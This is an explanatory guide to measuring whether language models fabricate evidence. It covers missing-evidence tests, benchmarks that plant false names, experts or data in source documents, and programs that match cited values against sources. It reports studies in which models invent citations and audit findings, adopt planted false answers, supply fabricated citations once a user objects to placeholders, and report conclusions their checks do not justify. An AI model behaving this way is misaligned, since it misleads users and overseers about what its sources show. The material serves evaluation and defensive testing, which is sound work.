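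The Claude models fabricated no evidence on the tickets, even though Sonnet had fabricated it on 90% of the required forms about social-media posts. A good result on one kind of document may not carry over to another. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly, so the Claude models were not simply declining every ticket.

Instructions against fabrication can also lose their effect when a model has to fill in a form. Telling models to stick to the evidence sharply reduced unsupported claims in Mohammadi's pilot. In an earlier version of Usman's prose task, a ban on inferring sentiment cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. On the required form, the same ban made no difference for four of six models, with ten trials each. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it left the fields null.

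PhantomFill covers two kinds of artificial English-language material. Usman ran the commercial models through their makers' own tools, which may add hidden instructions. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but a tester can repeat the comparison on an organisation's own forms at little cost.

### RIKER and documents built from known facts

The clerk can read three documents to confirm that a name is missing, but a larger test needs another way to check. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* describes RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), a method that starts with the facts and generates the documents from them.

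A program fills a database with invented people, properties, dates and amounts, along with the relationships between them. It then inserts these facts into templates for leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. No language model writes the text. The documents share people, so an agent credited in a lease can also appear in a sales report and her own staff evaluation.

The database is also the answer key. It records which clauses each lease contains and which it lacks, so nobody has to search the finished documents to confirm that a clause is missing. Code checks the model's answers against the database, matching names exactly, allowing for different number formats and ignoring the order of lists.

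Besides questions about nonexistent people and companies, RIKER includes questions about details missing from a particular document, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The same question about a lease with a pet clause serves as an answerable counterpart.

RIKER's fabrication rate is the share of its unanswerable questions that the model gets wrong. This covers slightly more than invented evidence. For example, a model might report the pet deposit from a different lease. That amount does occur in the source set, so the error is closer to misattribution. Questions about nonexistent people avoid most of this ambiguity.

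In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used RIKER to test 35 open-weight models on document sets of about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. The table shows fabrication rates for six of the models.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
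| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.27% | 85.76% | Not tested |

These are best-case figures, because Roig reports each model's lowest rate at each length across the temperatures and hardware tested, and a user would not know in advance which settings produce it. Even so, at the shortest length the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models tested had rates of 10% or more.

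A tester should use documents as long as those in the real task. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next had similar fabrication rates on short documents, but at 200,000 tokens GLM 4.6's rate was nearly seven times Qwen3 Next's. Model size did not reliably predict fabrication either. At the shortest length, Llama 3.1 fabricated in 40% of cases with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion.

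Temperature mattered less than the choice of model. Roig compared the four settings in 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. A temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of them, which he takes as evidence against always using 0. But three of the four settings were above 0, so one of them would have given the lowest rate about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference. On these figures, 0 was a better first guess than the 53% suggests.

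At temperature 0, some models also repeated themselves until they reached the output limit when given long documents. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses to the 128,000-token set at temperature 0, compared with 2% at temperature 1. A response that never reaches a final answer should count as a format failure, since the model has neither used the escape value nor offered false evidence.

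Finding facts and not inventing them turned out to be largely separate skills. At the shortest length, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly, but on unanswerable questions GLM fabricated answers 3.37% of the time and Llama 49.50%. The two models would have scored about the same on a test with only answerable questions.

In the earlier RIKER paper, GLM 4.5's overall accuracy varied by only 1.5 points across four independently generated sets of documents. The software that runs a model can affect results more. DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 14.38% on one hardware platform and 6.35% on another at the same temperature, and Roig suspects that an older version of the software caused the difference. Testers should therefore record the software version along with the model's name.

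The models date from around the end of 2025, and Roig did not test commercial models such as GPT or Claude. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how leading models behave now, though the method works equally well on newer models.

### Paper Pilot and compulsory citations

Users often ask for more evidence than their documents contain. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) reproduced this situation with academic citations. They gave a model four real papers and asked it to review earlier research on six subtopics, with at least one citation for each. The last two subtopics were traps that none of the four papers supported.

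They ran three such scenarios under two sets of instructions. The first called for well-cited prose and allowed the model to draw on any literature from its training. The second limited it to the supplied papers, banned invented citations and required a placeholder for each unsupported subtopic. The placeholder had to describe the missing evidence, and it served as an escape value for running text.

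GPT-4o mini wrote ten drafts for each scenario under each set of instructions, and GPT-5.2 wrote five. A program extracted every citation and looked up its identifier in a public archive of papers. It counted a citation as fabricated if the identifier didn't exist or belonged to a paper with a different author or year.

| Model | Instructions | Fabricated citations | Trap subtopics marked with a placeholder | Trap subtopics covered without support |
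|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Any literature | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Supplied papers and placeholders | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | Any literature | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Supplied papers and placeholders | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Under the first set of instructions, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 citations, a quarter of its total. Seven had identifiers that didn't exist, and the other 27 attached the wrong author or year to a real identifier. GPT-4o mini fabricated none under the same instructions, but it wrote confidently about every trap subtopic without a citation. Jha and colleagues also checked each subtopic for support because a check limited to citations would have given GPT-4o mini a perfect score.

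GPT-5.2 also cited 41 real papers from outside the supplied set. Counting these as unsupported entities raises its rate from 25% to 56%. That would be the right count for the clerk, who wants evidence from her own documents, but it would overstate the model's errors here because the instructions allowed outside literature.

The second set of instructions worked very well, but it changed several things at once. The placeholder may have stopped the fabricated citations, or the restriction to supplied papers may have been enough on its own. A third version with the restriction but no placeholder would help separate the two effects.

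Jha and colleagues tested the same idea with numbers, using small artificial data sets. They asked for five findings, two of which required a figure that the data didn't contain, such as the running time of a model. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4o mini invented a number in all 60 cases where the figure was missing, and GPT-5.2 did so in 22 of 30. With rules that allowed placeholders, these counts fell to 16 and 0. The researchers consider the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that an escape value works less reliably for some models when the slot requires a number.

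They also had the user object after a model marked the gaps in its review, saying that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini then supplied a fabricated or outside citation for 26 of 36 trap subtopics, compared with 2 of 24 for GPT-5.2. Both models had marked nearly every gap in the main experiment, so a test that stopped after the first reply would have missed this difference. The clerk could add the same step by replying "I need a name for the file" when a model answers "not in the sources", then scoring the second answer as well.

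## Building tests with planted false evidence

Unlike a missing-evidence test, which gives the model nothing to find, a planted-evidence test supplies a false detail and records whether it appears in the answer. The clerk already has two versions of the contractor's letter, the original that names Ilse Tarnwick as the engineer and one that names nobody. She only has to write the planted version, which copies the original but names the engineer as Colin Ferrand.

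The original and planted versions differ in one name, so a consistent difference in the answers has to come from that name. The planted name should refer to the same kind of entity as the one it replaces, because a company name in place of a person's would read oddly and could make the model less likely to accept it. The planted name also has to be absent from the other documents. If they already mentioned a Ferrand on the council, the program couldn't determine which document the name in the answer came from.

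The clerk asks the same question as before, with the same form and escape value, and the program sorts the entry:

| Model's entry | Original letter | Planted letter | Letter without a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Tarnwick (true entity) | Correct | Plant not adopted; check for leftover copies of her name | Probable fault in the test |
| Colin Ferrand (planted entity) | Probable fault in the test | Plant adopted | Probable fault in the test |
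| Any other name (neither) | Wrong person or invention | Wrong person or invention | Wrong person or invention |
| not in the sources (no entry) | Missed an available answer | Plant not adopted | Correct |

Adopting a plant and inventing a name need different remedies. Cleaner documents, or instructions about which documents to trust, can reduce adoption, but a model may keep inventing names however clean the documents are. The clerk should therefore report two rates. The adoption rate is the share of runs with the planted letter in which the model enters "Colin Ferrand". The invention rate is how often the model enters a name that occurs in none of the documents.

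She also has to know that the model saw the planted evidence. This is easy with three short documents, but a search agent finds its own documents and may never open the altered one. *Lazy Grounding* (2026), which tests such agents, counts a planted answer as adopted only if the planted evidence came up during the run. It puts planted answers that the agent gave without seeing the evidence in a separate category.

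### What makes a plant false

If the letter in the clerk's test is the only document that names the engineer, "Colin Ferrand" is the correct reading of the planted version, and the model has no reason to doubt it. The test then shows only whether the model takes its answer from the document. To find out whether a model resists false evidence, the tester needs something that contradicts the planted evidence.

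That could be another document. The clerk could add Tarnwick's signature to the inspection log and leave Ferrand's name in the letter. She would then have to tell the model which document takes priority, because otherwise either name would be a defensible answer. Alternatively, she could plant a falsehood about a fact the model can already state correctly without the documents.

### RAG-Stress and one-entity edits

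Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *RAG-Stress*. They started with questions from existing collections, each with a passage that supported the right answer, and edited one assertion so that the passage supported a wrong answer of the same type. In their invented example, the edit moves the founding of the "Aster Institute" from Northbridge to Southbridge. In one real item, it changed the answer from *Tomb Raider* to *Uncharted*.

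Before showing a system any documents, they asked it each question on its own. Only the questions it answered correctly counted towards the main measure, so an error it would have made anyway couldn't pass for adoption. If *K* is that set of questions, the misleading rate is

MR = (questions in *K* answered with the planted entity and not the true one) / (all questions in *K*).

Suppose a system answers 400 of 500 questions correctly without documents. If it gives the planted answer to 60 of those 400 after reading the edited passages, its misleading rate is 15%.

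Fifteen systems took the test under two instructions. The strict instruction told the system to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft instruction told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table gives each system's misleading rate on one set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the answer within the passage.

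| Type of system | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large models accessed online | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning (rewards for good results) | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Under the strict instruction, a system that gives the planted answer is doing what it was told. The clerk wants answers from her documents, so she might worry more that the large models gave the edited passage's answer to only about a fifth of the questions. Their departures from it may be partly justified, because the other passages stayed unchanged and could still have supported the true answer. The soft column is closer to a measure of error. The soft instruction allowed the systems to overrule the passage, and they had just shown that they could answer the question, yet they sometimes gave the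 planted answer.

Each system's rate covers only the questions it could already answer, which differ between systems, so small differences in rate mean little. The evidence for the instruction's effect is stronger, because the strict rate was higher for every system on every question set and stayed higher when Zhou and colleagues reworded both instructions.

In a separate check on 500 questions with two small models, the strict instruction to follow the documents more closely raised adoption of planted answers by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points. With unedited passages, it produced no clear improvement on the questions the models had originally got wrong, a benefit that could have made the instruction worthwhile.

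On average, systems adopted the planted answer most often when it came near the end of the passage. In two further checks of 300 questions each, adoption rates under the strict instruction were about 10 percentage points higher at the end than in the middle. A tester should therefore put the true and planted names in the same place.

### Checking the edits and the matcher

Automatic edits that swap one name often go wrong. A later sentence may still contain the original answer, or the edit may disturb the relationship the question is about. Zhou and colleagues had annotators examine 1,000 edited passages, with two people judging each edit independently and a third settling disagreements.

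| Requirement | Edits that passed |
|---|---|
| The passage supports the planted answer | 94.6% |
| The relationship in the question is preserved | 94.1% |
| The text reads fluently | 94.7% |
| The original answer does not leak through | 97.1% |
| All four | 88.1% |

About one edit in eight failed at least one requirement. Removing the faulty edits raised the average gap between the two instructions only from 12.3 to 12.8 points, so they don't explain the gap. Faulty edits would matter more in a test with twenty items, where the researcher can and should read every item.

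Changing a passage's meaning without leaving telltale signs seems slightly harder than changing a name. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) had three annotators check each of 100 altered pieces of evidence. They judged 94% of the entity edits free of such signs, compared with 90% of the edits to meaning, though the sample is too small for that difference to mean much. Entity edits are also easier to score, because the tester knows the exact string to look for.

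The matcher also needs checking. Zhou and colleagues used one that ignored case, punctuation, articles and introductory phrases when looking for the true and planted answers. They compared its labels with human readings of 450 answers, 150 from each of its three categories.

| Matcher's label | True answer | Planted answer | Hedged | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True entity | 146 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
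| Planted entity only | 2 | 143 | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 9 | 6 | 71 | 64 |

The column headings show the human reading of the answers. Hedged and other answers count as correct in the last row, which leaves 26 errors. Twelve came from aliases or formatting, seven from hedging, five from answers that named several entities, and two from added explanations. The sample had equal numbers from each category, so these counts do not give the matcher's error rate on a normal run.

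Answers that name both the true and the planted entity need a separate rule, because the same two strings can appear whether or not the answer adopts the plant. If the planted entity is *Uncharted*, "*Tomb Raider*, although the passage gives *Uncharted*" rejects it, while "*Uncharted*, although I would have guessed *Tomb Raider*" adopts it. The matcher never counted an answer containing both as adoption. This rule could have hidden some adopted plants, but none of the 150 answers that the matcher labelled as true turned out to be a planted one. All the systems had been told to give a single short answer, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The clerk could add a fifth category for entries that contain both names and read those herself.

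*Lazy Grounding* accepts exact matches for short answers and sends the rest to a model judge. Three of its authors reviewed 48 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. The judge had instructions to score only the main final answer and ignore citations, table entries and values mentioned along the way. These instructions suit a test of whether planted evidence changes the agent's conclusion. The clerk would need to score the parts this judge ignores rather than the final answer, because an answer can reach the right conclusion and still cite the planted evidence for it.

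### Planted errors in an audit

When the task is to find planted errors, repeating one is the correct response. *When Auditors Fabricate* planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling such as "efficency", a reversed claim such as "fragile" for "robust", and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain". The answer key listed each error's page, original text and replacement. The study then gave Gemini 3.0 Pro links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the errors.

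| Condition | Papers supplied | Planted errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single document | 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batch | 10, in batches of 7 and 3 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Large batch | 48, in six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

The experimenters attribute the collapse to scale and advise auditors to limit batch size. But the "large" batches held eight papers each, and the larger "small" batch held seven. The model found 15 of the 21 errors in the batch of seven and no more than 2 of 24 in any batch of eight. One extra paper is unlikely to explain the drop, although the total workload might matter if the batches shared a conversation. The model also had to fetch every paper from its link and may have failed to open many of them. The experimenters acknowledge that they can't separate this possibility from overload.

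The model invented findings, such as "flying pancake", that resembled the absurd phrases planted in the papers, and it didn't report a problem. The experimenters suggest that it had inferred what sort of answer they expected. An exact search would have rejected every invented finding.

They scored the findings by exact and approximate matching, and a person settled disagreements over the page or type of error. In a paper containing the planted phrase "volcano dance", the model reported "disco dance". Exact matching would count this as an invention, but a loose approximate rule could wrongly count it as a find because the phrases share a word.

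Some findings fit neither category. In one paper, the model reported six errors, none of them planted. A string search can show whether the quoted text is in the paper, but an expert has to decide whether that text is a mistake, and no expert reviewed these six. Testers who plant errors in real documents will often face this problem, because the documents already contain other errors.

Outside the large batches, the model also found more of the absurd phrases (9 of 12) than of the misspellings (6 of 12) or reversed claims (6 of 12). These counts are small and come from a single run of one model, and "dolphin choir" made up 37 of the 60 absurd phrases in the scored papers. A model that had found it once could search for it again, so a repeat of the test should vary the phrases.

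### Fabricated market data

Planted evidence can influence what a model does without appearing in its answer. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* asked twelve models whether the price of an asset such as Bitcoin would rise over a set period, which nobody can reliably predict. A model could make a prediction, search the web or decline, and the study counted any prediction as a commitment. It varied the panel of market data shown with the question.

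| Data shown | Decisions that committed |
|---|---|
| Short panel: recent prices and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel of real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel with six fabricated indicators | 38.3% |
| Full panel, entirely fabricated apart from the asset's name | 36.8% |

The fabricated values were real figures for the same asset from another date, adjusted to keep the panel consistent, so the models had no way to detect the substitution. The fully fabricated panel raised commitment by about 12 points over the short panel, and the real panel raised it by about 13.

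The models in the 24.5% condition saw some market data, although the paper sometimes describes that condition as having no panel. The rate with no data at all was 6.5%, but it comes from a separate run with different cases, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The effect of adding the first few numbers is therefore less certain than the effect of lengthening the panel.

Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The three Claude models committed in 1.4% of decisions with the short panel, and in 40.3% with either the real panel or the fully fabricated one. Four models never committed with the short panel, the real panel or the panel with fabricated indicators, though the program couldn't read most of the output from one of them, Qwen3.7-plus. Three others committed at least 88% of the time in each of these three conditions.

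This experiment measures only the models' decisions because its answer form had no field for evidence. The program read only the line on which the model stated its choice. One model's reasoning mentioned a "confirmed downtrend" based on figures from the wrong date, but the same choice without any explanation would have received the same score. There was also no true answer for the planted evidence to replace, unlike with *Tomb Raider*. A tester who wanted to measure citations could add a required field for the figure that most supports the prediction, then compare the entry with the real and fabricated values.

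Even for a one-line decision, the results depended on the matching rule. A strict program accepted only lines beginning with "DECISION:", while a more lenient one also accepted "RESPONSE:" and a few equivalents. For some combinations of model and condition, the two programs' results differed by as much as 100 percentage points. The study reports both sets of results, which is good practice for any test that depends on a fixed format.

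### Invented experts

A tester can also plant false evidence in a conversation. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, had GPT-5.1 interview nine models about eight textbook topics, including natural selection and Newton's second law. In the first three questions, GPT-5.1 asked for the main idea, an example and a checkable detail. In the fourth, it introduced a nonexistent expert, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance", and asked the model to evaluate the expert's view. Baxi checked by hand and through Google Scholar that the fabrications didn't match anything real.

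Three model judges rated the factual accuracy of each answer from 0 to 1, and Baxi averaged their scores. No one compared a sample with human ratings, and no program searched the answers for the planted names. A plain search would not have been enough, because "I can find no record of a Professor Vance" and "Professor Vance makes a persuasive case" both contain her name, but only the second treats her as real. Having the model name the source of each claim in a separate field would largely solve this, since there is no reason to enter Vance there in an answer that questions her existence.

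The wording of the question is another problem, because a model asked to evaluate Vance's thesis may go along with the premise to be cooperative, as a student might in an oral exam. Baxi acknowledges this and proposes varying how firmly the interviewer presents the expert. The fifth question, which tests whether the model adds more invented details, only partly addresses the problem.

Baxi concludes that models which reject fabrications are more robust overall, citing a correlation of −0.817 between accuracy on the fourth question and the test's overall robustness index. But higher is better on both measures, so the negative correlation means that models that were more accurate on that question tended to score lower on the index. The index's formula may contribute to this, because it divides by a quantity that includes one measure of accuracy. The rankings are therefore a poor guide to which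 models resist invented experts.

Some tests measure whether the model believes the planted evidence. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) uses a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly a response asserts that the evidence is authentic. String comparison can't measure this. The two methods can also disagree about the same answer, since a model might call a document doubtful, which would lower the rating, and still list it as the source, which a string comparison would detect.

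### How planted documents give themselves away

Planted documents can differ from real ones in ways unrelated to their claims. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, encountered this problem while building a benchmark for reward models, which score answers during another model's training. They needed cases in which sources agreed, copied one another or conflicted, so they added their own documents where the real search results lacked the right mix.

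A simple formatting rule picked out most of the planted documents. It flagged any document that gave its date in a standard year-month-day format, contained no stray web page text and had fewer than 900 Chinese characters. In a collection of 1,760 planted documents and 16,140 originals, the rule flagged 90.5% of the planted documents and none of the originals. It also flagged none of 3,328 documents from unaltered search records.

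A model could learn the same cue and do well on the benchmark without comparing any evidence. In an adoption test, the cue could bias results in either direction. A model might reject a plant because it looks out of place, which would make the model seem more resistant than it is, or favor the plant because its text is cleaner.

Zhao and colleagues removed the cue by matching each planted document to the search results around it. They copied the punctuation style, date format, line layout, labels for a source's authority and leftover web-page text. The rule written to detect the old differences flagged nothing when applied again. This is good evidence that they removed this particular cue, but the rule could miss new differences.

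Placing the planted documents at the end of the list caused a separate problem, because the limit on input length often cut them off. With a limit of 15,872 tokens, 33.8% of the altered records lost every planted document. Inserting the planted documents at random positions and renumbering the whole list reduced this to 4.9%. In an adoption test, a model that never received the planted document would look the same as one that received it and didn't use it, so the tester should save the exact text sent to the model and search it for the planted name.

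The number of planted documents could also reveal the answer. At first, cases with conflicting sources received an average of 1.30 planted documents, while those with agreeing sources received 0.77 and the simplest cases received none. Someone who could recognise the planted documents could predict the broad type of case 72.9% of the time by counting them, compared with 54.3% by always guessing the most common type. Zhao and colleagues switched to adding a fixed number of documents per case, usually two, and filled any shortfall with documents on related subjects that didn't address the claim.

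The clerk avoids most of these problems by changing one name in an existing letter. She can still leave traces, such as a different font or a full name where the contractor normally uses initials. If she retypes the sentence in both the original and planted versions, both will have the same traces, and a file comparison can confirm that they differ only in the name.

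## Matching cited evidence against the sources

In the tests so far, the clerk knows which names to look for because she added them to the letter or removed them. An ordinary answer can cite anything, so her program has to search the documents for each item the model cites as evidence.

### The procedure

The pseudocode below assumes that each slot holds a value, such as a name or date, and the title of the document the model cites for it.

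```
texts   = saved copy of each document, exactly as sent to the model
aliases = list of other names for each entity, fixed before the run

for each answer:
    slots = parse(answer)
    if parsing fails: mark every expected slot UNREADABLE, go to next answer

    for each slot:
        if value is blank or the escape value: EMPTY, go to next slot

        names = normalise(value) plus its normalised aliases

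        if any name occurs as whole words in the cited text: FOUND IN CITED SOURCE
        else if any name occurs as whole words in another text: FOUND ELSEWHERE
        else: NOT FOUND
```

The program normalises the texts with the same rules before it searches them.

The saved texts have to be the ones the model received. If the clerk uploads a PDF and later searches a text version of it, a name that the conversion split across two lines could look invented. If a length limit cuts off part of a text, as it did for Zhao and colleagues, a search of the full text can wrongly match a name that the model never received.

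Retrieval causes a similar problem, because a system may fetch different passages each time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested fourteen language models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. They ran retrieval once, saved the passages and gave the same ones to every model.

A form is easy to parse because each field has a label, but in prose the program also has to work out which claim each citation belongs to. Zhang and colleagues told the models to write a marker after each claim, containing a section identifier and a short quotation. Their program removed the markers before splitting the answer into sentences, because punctuation inside a quotation would have created false sentence breaks. It then assigned each citation to the nearest preceding sentence that made a claim.

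GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, so under this rule only 49.6% of its claims had one. When each citation counted for up to five preceding claims, the figure rose to 86.3% for the same answers. Testers should therefore choose the rule before testing and publish it.

To normalise the clerk's documents, it is enough to convert the text to lower case, turn curly quotation marks and long dashes into plain ones, reduce each run of spaces or line breaks to one space, and put dates into a single format. Going further can hide real differences. For example, deleting all punctuation turns 1.5 metres into 15 metres.

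The date "03/05/2024" means 3 May in Britain and 5 March in the United States, so the clerk has to state which order she assumes. The contractor's letter gives only "3 May", which shouldn't match a full date because the program would have to supply the year.

The alias list covers names that normalisation can't connect, such as a firm's full name and its abbreviation. Zhou and colleagues traced nearly half of their matcher's errors to aliases and formatting, so the list is worth some effort. The clerk should write it before she reads the answers, because adding an alias whenever an entry seemed to deserve one would favour the models whose answers she had read most closely. Each alias should also refer to only one entity, so "the engineer" can't be an alias if the documents mention two engineers.

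Searching for whole words prevents "Reeve" from matching "Reeves". But standard search tools treat a hyphen as a break between words, so a search for record 112 would match "FB-112". For record numbers, the program should also reject any match next to a hyphen. For people, it has to search for the complete name, because "Ilse" and "Reeve" occur separately in the clerk's documents, although "Ilse Reeve" is an invented person.

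### Verdicts and rates

| Verdict | When the program gives it | Filled slot? | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the cited source | The value or an alias occurs in the document that the slot cites | Yes | No |
| Found elsewhere | It occurs only in another document | Yes | No, but probably a misattribution |
| Not found | It occurs in none of the documents | Yes | Yes |
| Empty | The slot is blank or holds the escape value | No | No |
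| Unreadable | The program can't extract the value | No | Unknown |

When a slot cites a document that isn't in the source set, the program searches all the texts for the value and checks the document's title as a separate entity. If the title gets "not found", a lookup in outside registers can show whether the document exists.

Let *C* be the number of slots found in the cited source, *E* the number found elsewhere and *N* the number not found. Then

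fabrication rate = *N* / (*C* + *E* + *N*)

share of answers with a fabrication = (answers with at least one "not found") / (answers that the program could read).

Unreadable output doesn't enter either formula, so the clerk should report it separately, as in the missing-evidence tests.

### Six slots worked through

Suppose the three documents contain only these lines:

- Inspection log: "Record FB-112. 3 May 2024. Rust on both cables."
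- Council minutes: "14 May 2024. Daniel Reeve in the chair. The council closed the footbridge at once on the advice of Northgate Civil Engineering."
- Contractor's letter: "Our engineer, Ilse Tarnwick, examined the cables on 3 May and advises closing the bridge."

The clerk's alias list has one entry, which maps NCE to Northgate Civil Engineering. Her date rule puts the day first. She asks three questions, and each answer has two slots.

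| Answer | Slot | Value | Cited source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date of inspection | 03/05/2024 | Inspection log | Found in the cited source |
| 1 | Record number | FB-112 | Inspection log | Found in the cited source |
| 2 | Firm that advised closure | NCE | Council minutes | Found in the cited source |
| 2 | Engineer | Ilse Tarnwick | Council minutes | Found elsewhere |
| 3 | Survey the council used | Harlow Structural Survey | Council minutes | Not found |
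| 3 | Cost of repairs | not in the sources | None | Empty |

The date matches because the program converts both "03/05/2024" and "3 May 2024" to 2024-05-03. "NCE" matches through the alias list. A program that ignored word boundaries would also have accepted "NCE", but only because "once" contains those letters. The engineer's name is real, but it comes from the letter, not the minutes.

The clerk found three slots in the cited source, found one elsewhere and did not find the other, so the fabrication rate is 1 / (3 + 1 + 1), or 20%. One of the three answers (33%) contains a fabrication. The table shows how both figures change if the clerk leaves out some of her rules.

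| Rules in use | Slots not found | Fabrication rate | Answers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| No alias list | 2 of 5 | 40% | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| No alias list and no date conversion | 3 of 5 | 60% | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The model's answers are identical in all three rows. A published rate therefore means little without the matching rules.

### How the denominator changes the result

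Dividing by all six slots instead of the five filled ones would lower the clerk's rate from 20% to 17%. The rate per slot and the share of answers containing a fabrication can differ by much more. Suppose two models each write 20 answers with five filled slots per answer, and ten of each model's 100 entries occur nowhere in the documents. Both have a fabrication rate of 10% per slot. If one model's fabrications all fall in two answers and the other's are spread over ten, then 10% of the first model's answers contain a fabrication, compared with 50% of the second's. Someone who discards every answer containing a fabrication would much prefer the first model.

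The share of answers with at least one invention also rises with length. If each filled slot independently has a 5% chance of holding an invention, the share is 1 − 0.95^*k* for answers with *k* filled slots, which is 5% for one slot and 40% for ten. Comparing one model's short answers with another's long answers on this measure would therefore be unfair.

Leaving out empty slots can reverse a ranking, as it did in the guideline study. Zhang and colleagues measured how many claims were fully supported by their quotations, so a higher figure is better.

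| Model | Fully supported claims | Share of claims with an accepted quotation | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 44.1% (of 195) | 24.9% (of 345) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 244 | 37.8% (of 645) | 37.1% (of 658) |

Haiku leads in the first percentage column only because that percentage excludes the 150 claims for which it supplied no acceptable quotation. The count of all claims also depends on parsing. Haiku often quoted evidence instead of making its own claim, so little text remained after the program removed the markers. Only 345 of its 792 sentences counted as claims, compared with 658 of 674 for Opus.

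The fabrication rate per filled slot has the same weakness. Publishing how many slots received each verdict solves this, because readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

### Quotations

An alias or a reformatted date is harmless in a name slot, but a quotation should match the source's wording exactly. When checking quotations, the program should therefore skip the alias list and date conversion, normalise only typographic details such as spacing and dashes, and search for the whole quotation as one unbroken string. The five verdicts stay the same.

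A minimum length is also necessary, because a quotation of one or two letters would match almost anything. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) includes such a minimum in a system that checks records against an organisation's requirements. A language model agent examines the record, and a separate program lists the completed checks and reports only the conclusions that those checks justify.

In one experiment with 240 tasks, the agent had to make judgments from text, such as whether a clinical trial admits only adults or whether a security advisory names the affected software. The program accepted a judgment only if the agent had read the text during that task and quoted at least eight characters of it verbatim; otherwise, the question stayed open.

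The program rejected 72 of the agent's 370 attempts, all of them because the quotation wasn't verbatim. It also rejected 80 of 441 attempts by two other versions of the agent, which didn't receive PRIME's directions about what to check next. Of those 80, 14 had a faulty quotation. In the other 66, the agent tried to judge something the program was supposed to look up in a field. No version of the agent quoted a text it hadn't read.

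A quotation can be rejected without being invented. Khosravi and Huo describe no normalisation, so some of the 72 could differ from the source only by a dash or a line break. Others could be paraphrases. Each failed attempt is counted, so the total may include several failures by one agent on the same text.

Eight characters is a low minimum for a quotation. The clerk's letter contains "the bridge", which has ten characters and would pass as evidence for almost any claim about the bridge. A better rule might require the quotation to occur only once in the document, which a program can check just as easily.

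A judgment can be wrong even when a long verbatim quotation accompanies it. Of the 298 judgments that passed the check, 30 were wrong according to the structured records. For example, the agent judged six trials to be open only to adults, although their minimum age was lower. Khosravi and Huo then added a second step, in which the same model had to reach the same verdict after seeing only the condition and the source text. This reduced the wrong judgments to 6 of 222. The second step blocked 19 wrong judgments but also 46 correct ones.

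With both steps in place, the scoring counted two of the agent's conclusions as unsupported, both involving product names. One advisory, for instance, used the name "AWS API MCP Server", which differs from the product's identifier in the software registry. The scoring counted a product as named only if the text contained the registered name or a distinctive part of it. An alias list might have changed these verdicts, so at least some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

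PRIME also shows why a program should enforce such rules. In a larger experiment with 480 tasks, where all the checks were simple lookups, an agent that could see the requirements and its own results still reported unjustified conclusions in 26.7% of tasks. When the program could refuse a conclusion, the rate was zero by design, because the program enforced the same rules used for scoring. The 26.7% rate suggests that giving a model the rules and asking it to check its own work isn't enough.

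### What a verbatim quotation leaves out

Zhang and colleagues accept a quotation if it matches the cited section character for character, or if it matches after normalisation. Normalisation ignores case, spacing, list bullets, table markup and the guideline's own reference markers, and treats different kinds of dashes and quotation marks as the same. They also accept a quotation containing an ellipsis if the pieces on either side occur in the section in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two pieces must remain.

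The first two columns of figures below are percentages of all citations, and the last two are percentages of all claims.

| Model | Quotation matches exactly | Quotation accepted under any rule | Claim has an accepted quotation | Claim fully supported, by a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
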